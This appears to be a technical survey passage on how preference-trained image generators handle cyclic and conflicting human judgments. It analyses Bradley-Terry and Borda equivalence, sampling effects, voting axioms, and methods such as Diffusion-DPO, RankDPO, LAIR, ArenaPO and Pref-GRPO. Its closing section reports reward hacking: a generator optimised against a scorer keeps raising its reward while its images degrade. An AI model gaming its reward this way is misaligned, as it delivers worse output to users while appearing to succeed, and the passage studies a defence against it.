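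Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed wins to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the Borda result for training on human feedback. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score function that can take any form. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores. Without it, the loss for an image that won every comparison would keep falling as the image's score rose. The theorem covers all hidden context, their term for anything that influences the labels but is not given to the model as input. Hidden context includes who the viewer is and which criterion the viewer used, so the result applies to cycles caused by disagreement between people and to cycles within one person's choices.

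They also tested the theorem on artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 was worth $a$ to everyone, while an option $a$ of 0.8 or more was worth $2a$ to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average value. For example, option 0.9 has a higher average value than option 0.6 but a lower Borda count (0.50 against 0.70).

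### The fit to the running example

With equal sampling, the Borda scores in the running example are 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. Setting B's learned score to zero and solving the condition gives learned scores of about −0.27 for A and +0.27 for C.

| Contest | Observed result | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 43% |
| B against C | B wins 60% | B wins 43% |
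| C against A | C wins 80% | C wins 63% |

The model predicts that C beats B 57% of the time, but B actually beats C 60% of the time. In each of the three pairs, the predicted win rate for the image the group prefers is about 17 points too low. The three errors are equal because each image's errors against its two opponents must cancel. The fit keeps only the part of the votes that a ranking can express, which excludes the cycle.

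None of the 100 viewers holds the resulting order, C, B, A, and it agrees with the majority only on C against A. It predicts individual choices correctly 53% of the time, whereas the order B, C, A or C, A, B would be right 60% of the time. More labels would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

The abstract of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* states that on cyclic preferences any Bradley-Terry reward model "behaves like a random guess". This is nearly true of the fitted model here, but "any" is too strong, because some scores do better than the ones that minimise the loss.

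Training then turns small score gaps into large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score lead of 0.27 makes the ratio of one image's probability to another's about 15 times what it was under the reference model. If the reference model makes the three images equally often, the ideal policy shows C about 93% of the time, B 6% and A 0.4%. A policy that always showed B would beat this ideal policy in 59% of votes, mostly because voters prefer B to C 60% of the time.

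A larger $\beta$ makes the result less extreme. At $\beta = 1$, the policy shows C 43% of the time, and always showing B would win 52% of votes against it. The final probabilities also depend on the reference model, because the Borda order determines only how much each image's probability grows. If the reference model made B twenty times as often as C, the trained policy would still make B slightly more often.

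### A balanced cycle leaves the ideal policy unchanged

Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. Each image wins half its comparisons. Only equal scores satisfy the condition, because the loss is strictly convex in the score differences. The fitted model therefore gives even odds for every comparison, and the ideal policy is the reference model.

Training with the standard loss produces the same policy whether the group's preferences are strong but circular, with every majority 90 to 10, or all viewers are indifferent and choose at random.

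Reducing the votes on each pair to a single majority verdict before training can turn an uneven cycle into a balanced one. Halpern and colleagues report that many language-model developers do this. In the running example, every contest would then count as a 100 to 0 win, so C would lose the benefit of its larger victory over A, and the ideal policy would match the reference model. In general, training on majority verdicts ranks options by the number of contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule.

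### A majority favourite can lose without a cycle

In a different group, 50% of viewers rank the images A > B > C, 5% rank them A > C > B, and 45% rank them B > C > A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 95 to 5, so there is no cycle and A is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, at 0.70, compared with 0.55 for A and 0.25 for C.

The best fit scores B 0.44 points above A and predicts that B beats A in 61% of votes. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model, the ideal policy shows B about 99% of the time, but a policy that always showed A would beat the ideal policy in 55% of votes.

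B comes first because it beats C by a wide margin. Its win rate against C is 40 points higher than A's, which outweighs the 10 points by which it trails A when the two are compared directly. Nobody ranks C first, but if viewers had compared only A and B, training would have favoured A.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), a paper on choosing options from noisy comparisons, describes the same pattern and proves that a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, then $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and at least as often as $j$ beats $k$. Here A would have to beat C at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet the condition, so the Condorcet and Borda winners can differ only when the Bradley-Terry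 assumption is false.

### The choice of pairs can decide the winner

The Borda result depends on sampling all pairs equally. If the collector leaves out one of the three pairs in the running example, scores can fit the other two exactly, and the winner depends on which pair is missing.

| Missing pair | Fitted order | Most frequent image at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A, 98% |
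| A and B | B, C, A | B, 98% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C, over 99.9% |

Each order is the ranking of one of the three viewer groups. All three fits are perfect, so a low training loss does not show that group taste is cyclic.

According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), exact Bradley-Terry scores exist whenever the score gaps sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. The running example failed this test earlier. Comparisons without a loop, such as those from one Pick-a-Pic session, pass automatically, so a good fit to one prompt's choices cannot show that taste is transitive. The paper also warns that exact scores may not measure considered judgment, since a habitual preference for familiar formats, for instance, fits the formula perfectly.

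Less extreme changes can also reverse the result. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study direct preference optimisation when the two options in each pair come from independent draws. Image $i$ then appears with probability $\mu_i$ in each draw, and their best-fit condition implies that the scores follow the weighted win rate

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}$$

where a draw against itself counts as half a win. Suppose that B accounts for 70% of draws in the running example, and A and C for 15% each. The weighted win rates are 0.525 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.475 for C, the reverse of the order under equal sampling. If C accounts for 70% instead, B comes first. Showing an image more often helps the images that beat it.

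Chen and colleagues prove that the solution depends on the sampling unless the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If nearly all draws come from two images, the best scores must reproduce the win rate between those two. So if the same scores are best for every way of sampling, they must reproduce the win rate for every pair, which is what the Bradley-Terry model requires. Collecting more labels in the same way therefore reduces random error but not this dependence.

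Near-duplicates have the same effect as oversampling. If a generator makes four almost identical versions of B alongside A and C, and viewers compare all pairs equally often, A gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity.

Sampling is harder to control when training runs in rounds and each new policy supplies the images for the next comparisons. Chen and colleagues analyse this for identity preference optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation that works with win rates, and reach similar conclusions for direct preference optimisation. A balanced cycle has an equilibrium at the uniform policy, but small departures can grow into lasting oscillations. Suppose three images form a cycle in which each beats the next 60 to 40, $\beta = 0.1$, and all images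 are drawn from the latest policy. By their formula, oscillations then develop if the latest policy's weight in the next round's reference model is above about 0.82. In their simulations on 118 cyclic cases built from text ratings, the oscillations grew stronger as this weight rose.

### Borda as a voting rule

Choosing C in the running example is defensible. Fewer viewers rank C last than rank A or B last, and C beats A by more than it loses to B. The Borda score reflects those margins, whereas a rule that counts only wins would produce a three-way tie. In the example without a cycle, 95% of viewers rank B first or second, while 45% rank A last. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* calls the Borda score the most robust benchmark for general problems where preferences may be cyclic.

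Halpern and colleagues cite the classic complaint that Borda rewards broad, moderate approval, so it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. An image generator trained this way would move towards pictures that few viewers rank low. That may suit a product that shows everyone the same image, but it's less attractive for creative work.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues against choosing a single winner when there is no Condorcet winner, because one output cannot represent the group's disagreement. The penalty for straying from the reference model does leave the ideal policy with some variety. But the proportions of 93%, 6% and 0.4% come from $\beta$ and the reference model, not from the sizes of the groups that rank C, B and A first (40%, 40% and 20%). Later sections cover policies that mix images according to the votes.

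The Borda score depends on how many people rank an image in each position, but not on how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an option's Borda count is its average percentile across people's orderings. Suppose the 20 viewers who rank A first rate A, B and C at 1.0, 0.1 and 0. The other 80 care less, and rate their first choice 0.3, their second 0.2 and their last 0.1. The votes are the same as in the running example, but A now has the highest average rating, at 0.32, followed by C at 0.20 and B at 0.18. A still has the lowest Borda score and hardly ever appears.

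Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people's deviations from the average rating are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the learned order generally matches the order of average ratings. But they prove that when hidden context affects the choices, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average ratings from comparisons alone.

Viewers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. The 20 viewers who rank A first dislike C most. If they claimed to prefer B to A, B's Borda score would rise to 0.6, equal to C's. The ideal policy would then show B and C about equally often instead of showing C 93% of the time. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but users who know that their choices shape a generator might.

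### Broken axioms and lost satisfaction

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, which are requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank $i$ above $j$ whenever everyone prefers $i$ to $j$. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the model can express it, the rule must return that ranking.

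With unrestricted scores and equal sampling, the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers $i$ to $j$, then anyone who prefers $j$ to a third image also prefers $i$ to it, so $i$ has the higher Borda score. However, the fit fails pairwise majority consistency. In the example without a cycle, every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, but the fit gives B, A, C.

Ge and colleagues study a model that cannot set each option's score independently. Each option has a fixed list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for all options. Voters' rankings also come from weighted sums of these features. They prove that under these restrictions, the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses can violate both axioms, even when every pair appears equally often. The model can rank one option below another even though every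 voter prefers the first.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the construction behind the proof. Two options have nearly identical features, and all voters agree on which is better. Because the pair is so similar, it has little effect on the loss, and the weights that best fit the larger contrasts between other options rank this pair in the wrong order.

The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues mention a later extension to richer score functions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for fitting weighted sums that violates the axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit, including on data with cycles.

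*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) addresses how much viewers lose, which axioms don't measure. It gives each user a private utility between 0 and 1 for every option. Each user chooses between two options according to a Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between that user's utilities is multiplied by a constant, written here as $\eta$. Someone who cares little therefore chooses almost at random, so the overall win rates contain some information about how strongly users feel.

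Distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the satisfaction they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

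At $\eta = 5$, a user who values one image at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only about 40% of the achievable average utility.

Training through a single Bradley-Terry score has a worse guarantee. Without a penalty for straying from the reference model, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most of order $\eta^2$. When the policy must stay near the reference model, the worst-case distortion grows at least exponentially with $\eta$, and if the two options in a pair come from correlated draws, it can't be bounded in terms of $\eta$ alone. In this analysis, direct preference optimisation is equivalent to fitting a score and then maximising it, so the same results apply. Nash learning, which a later section explains, has a distortion of about $\eta/2$ in all these settings.

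These are worst cases over every possible population, and they do not depend on cycles. They do not predict how much satisfaction an image generator trained on Pick-a-Pic would lose. The milder results do not cover Pick-a-Pic's sampling, because the two images in a pair are not independent draws from one distribution.

### How much carries over to Diffusion-DPO

The calculations above are exact for an ideal policy that can give each image any probability and is trained on unlimited labels with the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. Diffusion-DPO uses improvements in denoising error instead of probabilities, and minimises an upper bound on that loss.

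Part of the Borda result remains exact at the start of training. Every margin is then zero, so every label has the same influence at a given timestep. Averaged over the labels, the first gradient pushes the gain on each image up or down in proportion to its wins minus its losses. With 100 votes on each pair in the running example, this difference is +40 for C, 0 for B and −40 for A. The initial push therefore follows the Borda order for a network of any size. Its effect on the pictures is less certain, because all three images share one set of weights and a change that improves the denoising of C may also improve that of A.

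For a balanced cycle, the average gradient is zero at the first training step, and the reference model already has the lowest possible loss. Other models may have the same loss, because the Diffusion-DPO loss does not change if the network gets better or worse at denoising all three images by the same amount.

After the first step, the correspondence is looser. If the network could set the gain on every image freely at every timestep, the separate Bradley-Terry fits at each timestep would all have the same solution. A real network can't do this, because A and C look almost the same at high noise levels, so it can't treat them very differently, and because the gain on an image can never exceed the reference model's error on it. Even exact gains would not guarantee that the generator produced C 93% of the time, since denoising error tracks probability only approximately.

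Limited capacity has a similar effect across prompts. A diffusion network is far more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, so the theorem by Ge and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly. But the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so fitting a strong preference on one prompt can still disturb a weaker preference on another.

Sparse labels are a more basic difficulty. Suppose the three pairs in the example have one label each, from three different randomly chosen viewers. The labels put C first 32% of the time, B 24% and A 12%, and form a circle in the remaining 32% of cases. If they form a circle, the best scores are equal. Otherwise, the loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, so the outcome depends on when training stops as well as on $\beta$. In practice, most image pairs have just one label, and a win rate exists only as an average over many pairs of similar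 images, where the network determines which images count as similar.

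## Do ranked lists solve the problem?

Several newer methods train on ranked lists of images instead of isolated pairs. A list carries more information than a pair, and their reported results are better than those of Diffusion-DPO. But the usual model of rankings still gives each image a single score, so, like the Bradley-Terry model, it can't represent a cycle.

### Choosing the best of what remains

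The Plackett-Luce model is the Luce model, which appeared earlier in the calculation of how often small panels produce cycles, under the name used in preference training. A viewer ranks a list by repeatedly choosing the best remaining image, with probabilities proportional to the images' weights. If each weight is $e^r$, where $r$ is the image's hidden score, the probability of a complete ranking of $K$ images is

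$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \succ \dots \succ x_K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(c,x_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(c,x_j)}}$$

Suppose three images have weights 5, 3 and 2. A viewer picks the first as the favourite with probability 5/10 and then the second over the third with probability 3/5, so 30% of viewers should rank the images in that order.

With two images there is only one choice to make, so the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. In longer lists, every pair still follows Bradley-Terry, so the predicted majorities cannot form a cycle.

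Rafailov and colleagues derived a list version of direct preference optimisation in an appendix. The steps are the same as for pairs, and $Z(c)$ cancels in every choice. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the same loss for language models and adds a safeguard against errors in a given list's ranking.

For a diffusion model, the gain $g_t$ (the policy's improvement over the reference model in denoising an image) can again stand in for the log-ratio. With $s_k = \beta T\lambda(t)\,g_t(x_k)$, the loss for one list is

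$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a viewer ranks three images in the order A, B, C, and their values of $s$ are 1.0, −0.4 and −1.0. The model gives A a 72% chance of being picked first and B a 65% chance of being picked next. The whole ranking has a probability of 47%, so the loss is 0.76. At the start of training, all six rankings were equally likely, so the loss was 1.79.

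This loss treats the positions in a list unequally. The first update pushes the top, middle and bottom images of a three-image list by +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83. Splitting the same list into its three pairs would give +1, 0 and −1. In a list of ten, the gap in push between the ninth and tenth images is nine times the gap between the first and second, so early training most strongly separates the worst images from each other.

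### The running example with full rankings

Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the 100 rankings in the running example (20 of A, B, C; 40 of B, C, A; and 40 of C, A, B) gives weights of about 0.26 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.43 for C.

Each ranking consists of two choices, first among three images and then between the remaining two. Over the 200 choices, viewers pick C 80 times and A and B 60 times each. B's weight is higher than A's because B was picked as often as A but was available for only 60 of the second choices, compared with 80 for A.

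| Contest | Votes | Bradley-Terry, fitted to pairs | Plackett-Luce, fitted to rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 43% | A wins 46% |
| B against C | B wins 60% | B wins 43% | B wins 41% |
| C against A | C wins 80% | C wins 63% | C wins 62% |

Both fits put the images in the order C, B, A and get two of the three majorities wrong. Plackett-Luce predicts that C beats B 59% of the time, but 60% of viewers prefer B. It also predicts that C, B, A will be the most common ranking, held by 23% of viewers, although nobody holds it. In total, it assigns half of the probability to rankings that nobody holds.

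With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that generates the three images equally often, the ideal policy shows C about 97% of the time, compared with 93% after training on pairs. A policy that always showed B would win 60% of votes against this ideal policy. If a third of the viewers held each of the three rankings, the weights would be equal and the ideal policy would be the reference model, just as with pairs.

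Ranked lists don't ensure that a majority favourite gets the highest score either. In the earlier group without a cycle, A is the Condorcet winner, but fitting Plackett-Luce to the rankings raises the predicted probability that B beats A from 61% to 66%.

### From clicks to lists: Diffusion-LPO

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the Plackett-Luce model to image generators in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*. Their method, Diffusion-LPO, combines the user feedback for each caption into one ranked list and trains the generator to prefer each image to all those below it. They argue that feedback on images often contains an implicit ranking, which training on separate pairs ignores.

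A ranked list built from human choices in Pick-a-Pic can include a preference the user never expressed. If a user picks A over B and then C over A, the implied list is C, A, B, but the user never compared C with B. Ranking C above B assumes that the user's taste is transitive. If A instead beats both B and C, the choices don't determine whether B or C should come second.

The number of inferred preferences grows quickly with the length of a session. An uninterrupted session of 16 comparisons, about the average per prompt, covers 17 images. A full ranking of those images contains 136 pairwise preferences, but the user expressed only 16 of them, and the other 120 are inferred. Many of these are useful extra training data if tastes are transitive, but otherwise some are wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the session.

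Clicks can also contradict each other outright, for instance when several people judge the same images. A single ranking must contradict at least one majority in every circle, however the developer builds it. In the running example, the rankings that fit the votes best reverse one of the two 60-to-40 majorities, either A over B or B over C, which gives B, C, A or C, A, B. Both fit the votes better than C, B, A, the order both models learn. But training on one combined list discards the size of each majority, and because nothing in the list contradicts its order, the loss can keep falling as the score gaps widen.

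Bai and colleagues report that Diffusion-LPO consistently outperforms pairwise training in text-to-image generation, image editing and alignment with individual users' preferences. Their models include a tuned version of SDXL. Diffusion-LPO and Diffusion-DPO both give each image a single score, so these results are evidence that ranked lists are useful, but not that they capture cyclic taste.

### More weight at the top of the list: RankDPO

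RankDPO, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, breaks each ranked list into all its pairs, applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to each, and weights some pairs more than others. It does not use the Plackett-Luce formula. *LiPO* (2024) had already applied similar objectives to language models, taking them from learning-to-rank, the field that studies how to order search results.

For images $i$ and $j$ at positions $k_i$ and $k_j$, the weight is

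$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{q_i} - 2^{q_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+k_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+k_j)}\right|$$

where $q$ is an image's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The first factor is larger when the images differ more in quality. The second is 0.53 for the top two positions and 0.19 for the second and third, so the best images matter most. This is the opposite of the Plackett-Luce loss, whose early updates concentrate on the bottom of the list.

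RankDPO trains on Syn-Pic, a synthetic dataset that keeps Pick-a-Pic's 58,000 prompts but replaces its images and human labels. Several generators made four new images for each prompt, and five scorers compared them. An image's quality $q$ is the share of these comparisons that it wins, which is its Borda score with the scorers as voters. The RankDPO paper puts the cost at about $186 for generating the images and under $20 for scoring them. It estimates that human labels for Pick-a-Pic would cost $47,950, at five cents per comparison.

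Five scorers can disagree in the same proportions as the running example: one ranks the images A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. The values of $q$ are then 0.6 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for A, so RankDPO trains on the list C, B, A. This list places C above B even though three of the five scorers prefer B. RankDPO also gives the pair C and B three times the weight of the pair B and A.

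The developers tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On DPG-Bench, which uses a visual question-answering model to check whether images match long prompts, RankDPO raised SDXL's score from 74.7 to 79.3, while Diffusion-DPO reached 76.7. Training took 6 GPU-days instead of 30. On T2I-CompBench, another test of prompt following, SDXL's score for colours rose from 58.8 to 72.3, but its score for spatial relations rose only from 21.3 to 24.5.

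The comparison with Diffusion-DPO changes the images, the labels and the loss at once, so it doesn't show how much the ranking itself contributes.

### Scores instead of labels: Diffusion LAIR

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, use the scores themselves as well as the order. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, groups the Pick-a-Pic images made for the same prompt and gives each image a score $r_i$ from PickScore, a scorer trained on human choices from that collection. It then turns the scores of the $N$ images in a group into weights centred on zero:

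$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Images that do better than average within the group get positive weights, and the others get negative ones. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the positive weight goes to the top image. Writing $s_i$ for an image's gain, multiplied by a weight for the timestep, the loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\rho}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

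The first term rewards the policy for denoising good images better than the reference model does and bad images worse. The second is a quadratic penalty with strength $\rho$. If each gain could vary freely, the minimum would be at $s_i = N w_i/(2\rho)$, so every image has a finite target, unlike in the Diffusion-DPO loss on a single labelled pair. The penalty also discourages the policy from getting worse at denoising all the images at once, which Diffusion-DPO does not penalize.

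LAIR uses human choices only indirectly, through PickScore. Because PickScore gives each image a single number, any cycle in those choices is lost before LAIR begins. In the running example, a scorer fitted to the viewers' choices would give A, B and C scores of −0.27, 0 and +0.27. At $\tau = 1$, LAIR's weights would be −0.085, −0.008 and +0.093, so training would promote C over B even though most viewers prefer B to C.

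Wang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and measured the results mainly with scorers. On PartiPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, LAIR raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.78 to 1.10, compared with 1.07 for Diffusion-DPO. On GenEval, which uses object detectors to check the contents of images, LAIR raised the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.4 to 51.4, compared with 43.3 for Diffusion-DPO, and SDXL from 55.1 to 59.2, compared with 57.2. However, SDXL's score for producing the right number of objects fell from 42.8 to 39.7.

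To find which information was most useful, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PartiPrompts. They trained one version of LAIR on only the order of the images and another on only which image was best. They also wrote their own implementation of RankDPO because its official code was unavailable.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 21.24 | 0.165 |
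| Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.354 |
| RankDPO, re-implemented | 21.64 | 0.398 |
| LAIR, order only | 21.73 | 0.579 |
| LAIR, best image only | 21.94 | 0.780 |
| LAIR, full scores | 21.99 | 0.811 |

Training with only the best image identified yields 95% of full LAIR's improvement in ImageReward, while training with the whole order yields 64%. This counts against the claim that pairwise training lacks complete rankings and needs them. But the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the value of order, because replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks also changes how strongly the weights favour the top image. The version trained on order might also have done better with a different temperature.

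In this experiment, RankDPO is only slightly ahead of Diffusion-DPO, so some of its original advantage may have come from Syn-Pic's newer images and cleaner labels. A re-implementation can also fall short of the original for other reasons.

### Strength of preference: *Arena as Offline Reward*

Preference labels record which image in a pair was preferred, but not how strongly. ArenaPO, the method in *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), still trains on pairs, but estimates the strength of each preference from the generators that made the images.

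ArenaPO first treats every human choice as a match between two generators and calculates a rating for each, with a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. It then treats an image's quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Let $\mu_D$ be the winner's mean minus the loser's, and $\sigma_D$ the square root of the sum of their variances. Given that the winner really was better, the expected quality gap is

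$$Q = \mu_D + \sigma_D\,\frac{\phi(\mu_D/\sigma_D)}{\Phi(\mu_D/\sigma_D)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. When HunyuanDiT, rated 23.41, beats SDXL, rated 21.55, the estimated gap is 1.97. When a generator rated 22.97 beats one rated 26.59, the gap is only 0.32, because such an upset was probably narrow. The loss subtracts a small multiple of $Q$ from the Diffusion-DPO margin, so the policy has to separate the images further when the estimated gap is large.

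The estimate depends on the generators' overall records, not on how many viewers preferred one image to the other. If one generator made all three images in the running example, $\mu_D$ would be zero for every pair and all the gaps would be equal, so C's 80 to 20 win over A would count the same as A's 60 to 40 win over B. If different generators made them, the gaps would reflect the generators' average performance over many prompts, and the ratings would still lie on one scale.

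Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and, separately, on a newer dataset, HPD v3. Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on Pick-a-Pic beat the original model 79.0% of the time, averaged over five scorers. Its ImageReward score on the HPSv2 test prompts was 0.688, against 0.171 for Diffusion-DPO. For SDXL the difference was much smaller, 1.044 against 1.016.

Li and colleagues also replaced the estimated gap with the same constant for every pair. With the best constant, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward score of 0.647, and its gain over Diffusion-DPO was 92% of ArenaPO's. On PickScore, the gain was about 81% of ArenaPO's. These results suggest that most of ArenaPO's advantage comes from requiring any margin at all, and that grading the margin by strength of preference adds less, although Li and colleagues describe the benefit of a uniform margin as limited.

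The choice of data also had a large effect. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on HPD v3 instead of Pick-a-Pic raised its ImageReward score from 0.171 to 0.584. On HPD v3, ArenaPO scored only 0.11 higher than Diffusion-DPO.

### The case for lists

Supporters of ranked lists can accept that Plackett-Luce fails on cycles and still argue that this matters little in practice. Training on separate pairwise labels discards much of the information available from a set of images for the same prompt. A full ranking of three images has six possible orders, so it can carry about 2.6 bits of information, while a single pairwise choice carries at most one. If most disagreements are mild and cycles are rare, recovering that information may improve a generator more than modelling cycles would.

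The experiments fit this argument. LAIR improves on Diffusion-DPO even though PickScore has already removed any cycles from LAIR's training signal. But none of these comparisons varies how cyclic the preferences are, so they can't show how much a method that represented cycles would add. The main automatic measures would not detect such an improvement because they give each image one score.

Theory gives ranked lists some further support, but does not clearly favour them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises a proof by Lee, Yi and Oh that longer rankings can reduce the amount of feedback needed if preferences follow the Plackett-Luce model and the rankings cover informative options. However, the same researchers found that splitting the lists into pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model was faster and worked better in practice. The paper also cites a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that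 small changes in near-certain preferences can greatly alter either model's predictions for other comparisons, although Plackett-Luce is less sensitive.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026), which measures how strongly texts express particular values, defends the single scale more directly. It argues that small cycles typically arise between items of similar intensity, and that Plackett-Luce sensibly gives such items similar scores. It aims to estimate a continuous score from noisy comparisons. In its tests, ranking six items at a time reached stable scores faster than pairwise methods with the same number of comparisons.

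That defence works when cycles come from random errors between close items, which earlier calculations showed is common. It fails when people hold strong but conflicting preferences, because a balanced cycle gives the items equal scores, just as indifference would.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) keeps the Plackett-Luce model but allows several types of user, each with separate scores. The running example needs only three types, with 20%, 40% and 40% of the viewers. If each type's scores for the images are far enough apart, its members almost always give the same ranking, and the three types together reproduce all the votes, including the cycle. The Plackett-Luce model can therefore describe all 100 viewers, but not with a single set of scores.

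## Can votes and win rates replace a single score?

A vote between two images doesn't require a hidden score for either one. If voters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, the three results together record the cycle. But a generator can't train directly on these results, so every method has to turn the votes into a reward for each image or a label for each pair. That step determines how the method handles cycles.

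Three recent methods use votes or win rates in different ways. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates as rewards in reinforcement learning. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) labels each pair by a vote among several scorers. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (CaPO; Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on each image's expected win rate against images from the reference model. In all three, the judgments come from models rather than people, although most of these models learned from earlier human choices or ratings.

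| Method | Voters | Result of the vote | Ties and cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO | One pairwise judge | A win rate for each image in a group | Images in a balanced cycle get equal win rates |
| BalancedDPO | Four scorers | One majority label for each pair | Cycles remain in the labels; the rule for ties is unclear |
| CaPO | One or three scorers | An average win rate for each image | One scorer cannot produce a cycle; conflicts between scorers average out |

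### Rewards within a group of images

Wang and colleagues released Pref-GRPO in August 2025. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from language-model training. Unlike Diffusion-DPO, GRPO doesn't need stored preference pairs, because the model learns from images it has just generated.

For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ images, and a reward model gives each image a reward $R_i$. The advantage of an image measures how far its reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations:

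$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training then makes the denoising steps that led to an image more likely if the image's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method keeps these changes small by limiting how much an update can gain from changing a step's probability and by adding the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. Many newer generators follow a fixed path once they have their starting noise, so the method adds fresh noise at every step. Each step then has a known bell-shaped distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate, unlike that of a finished image.

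In most work of this kind, $R_i$ comes from a scorer. Pref-GRPO replaces the scorer with a pairwise judge, which sees two images and picks the better one. The judge compares every pair in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The advantage formula stays the same, with $w_i$ in place of $R_i$.

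For a group consisting of images A, B and C from the running example, the training signal depends on whether the judge outputs vote shares or only winners. If it output the share of viewers who prefer each image in each pair, the average support would be 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, which are their Borda scores. The advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so training would promote C. But Pref-GRPO's judge outputs only a winner for each pair. Even if it always picked the majority's choice, each image would win one comparison and lose one. Every win rate would be 0.5 and every advantage zero, so these images would provide no training signal.

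Even reporting the exact levels of support would preserve only part of the information about margins. If all viewers ranked the images C, B, A, the win rates for A, B and C would be 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would again give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

### The "illusory advantage"

Wang and colleagues designed Pref-GRPO to prevent reward hacking, not to represent cyclic preferences. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the images get worse. When the team trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, to maximise its HPSv2 score, the images became heavily oversaturated after about 160 steps. With another scorer, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

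Pref-GRPO argues that scorers give very similar scores to images generated from the same prompt, so dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores turns trivial differences into large advantages. The paper calls this the "illusory advantage". Win rates are spread more widely between 0 and 1, so the paper expects them to be less sensitive to small errors.

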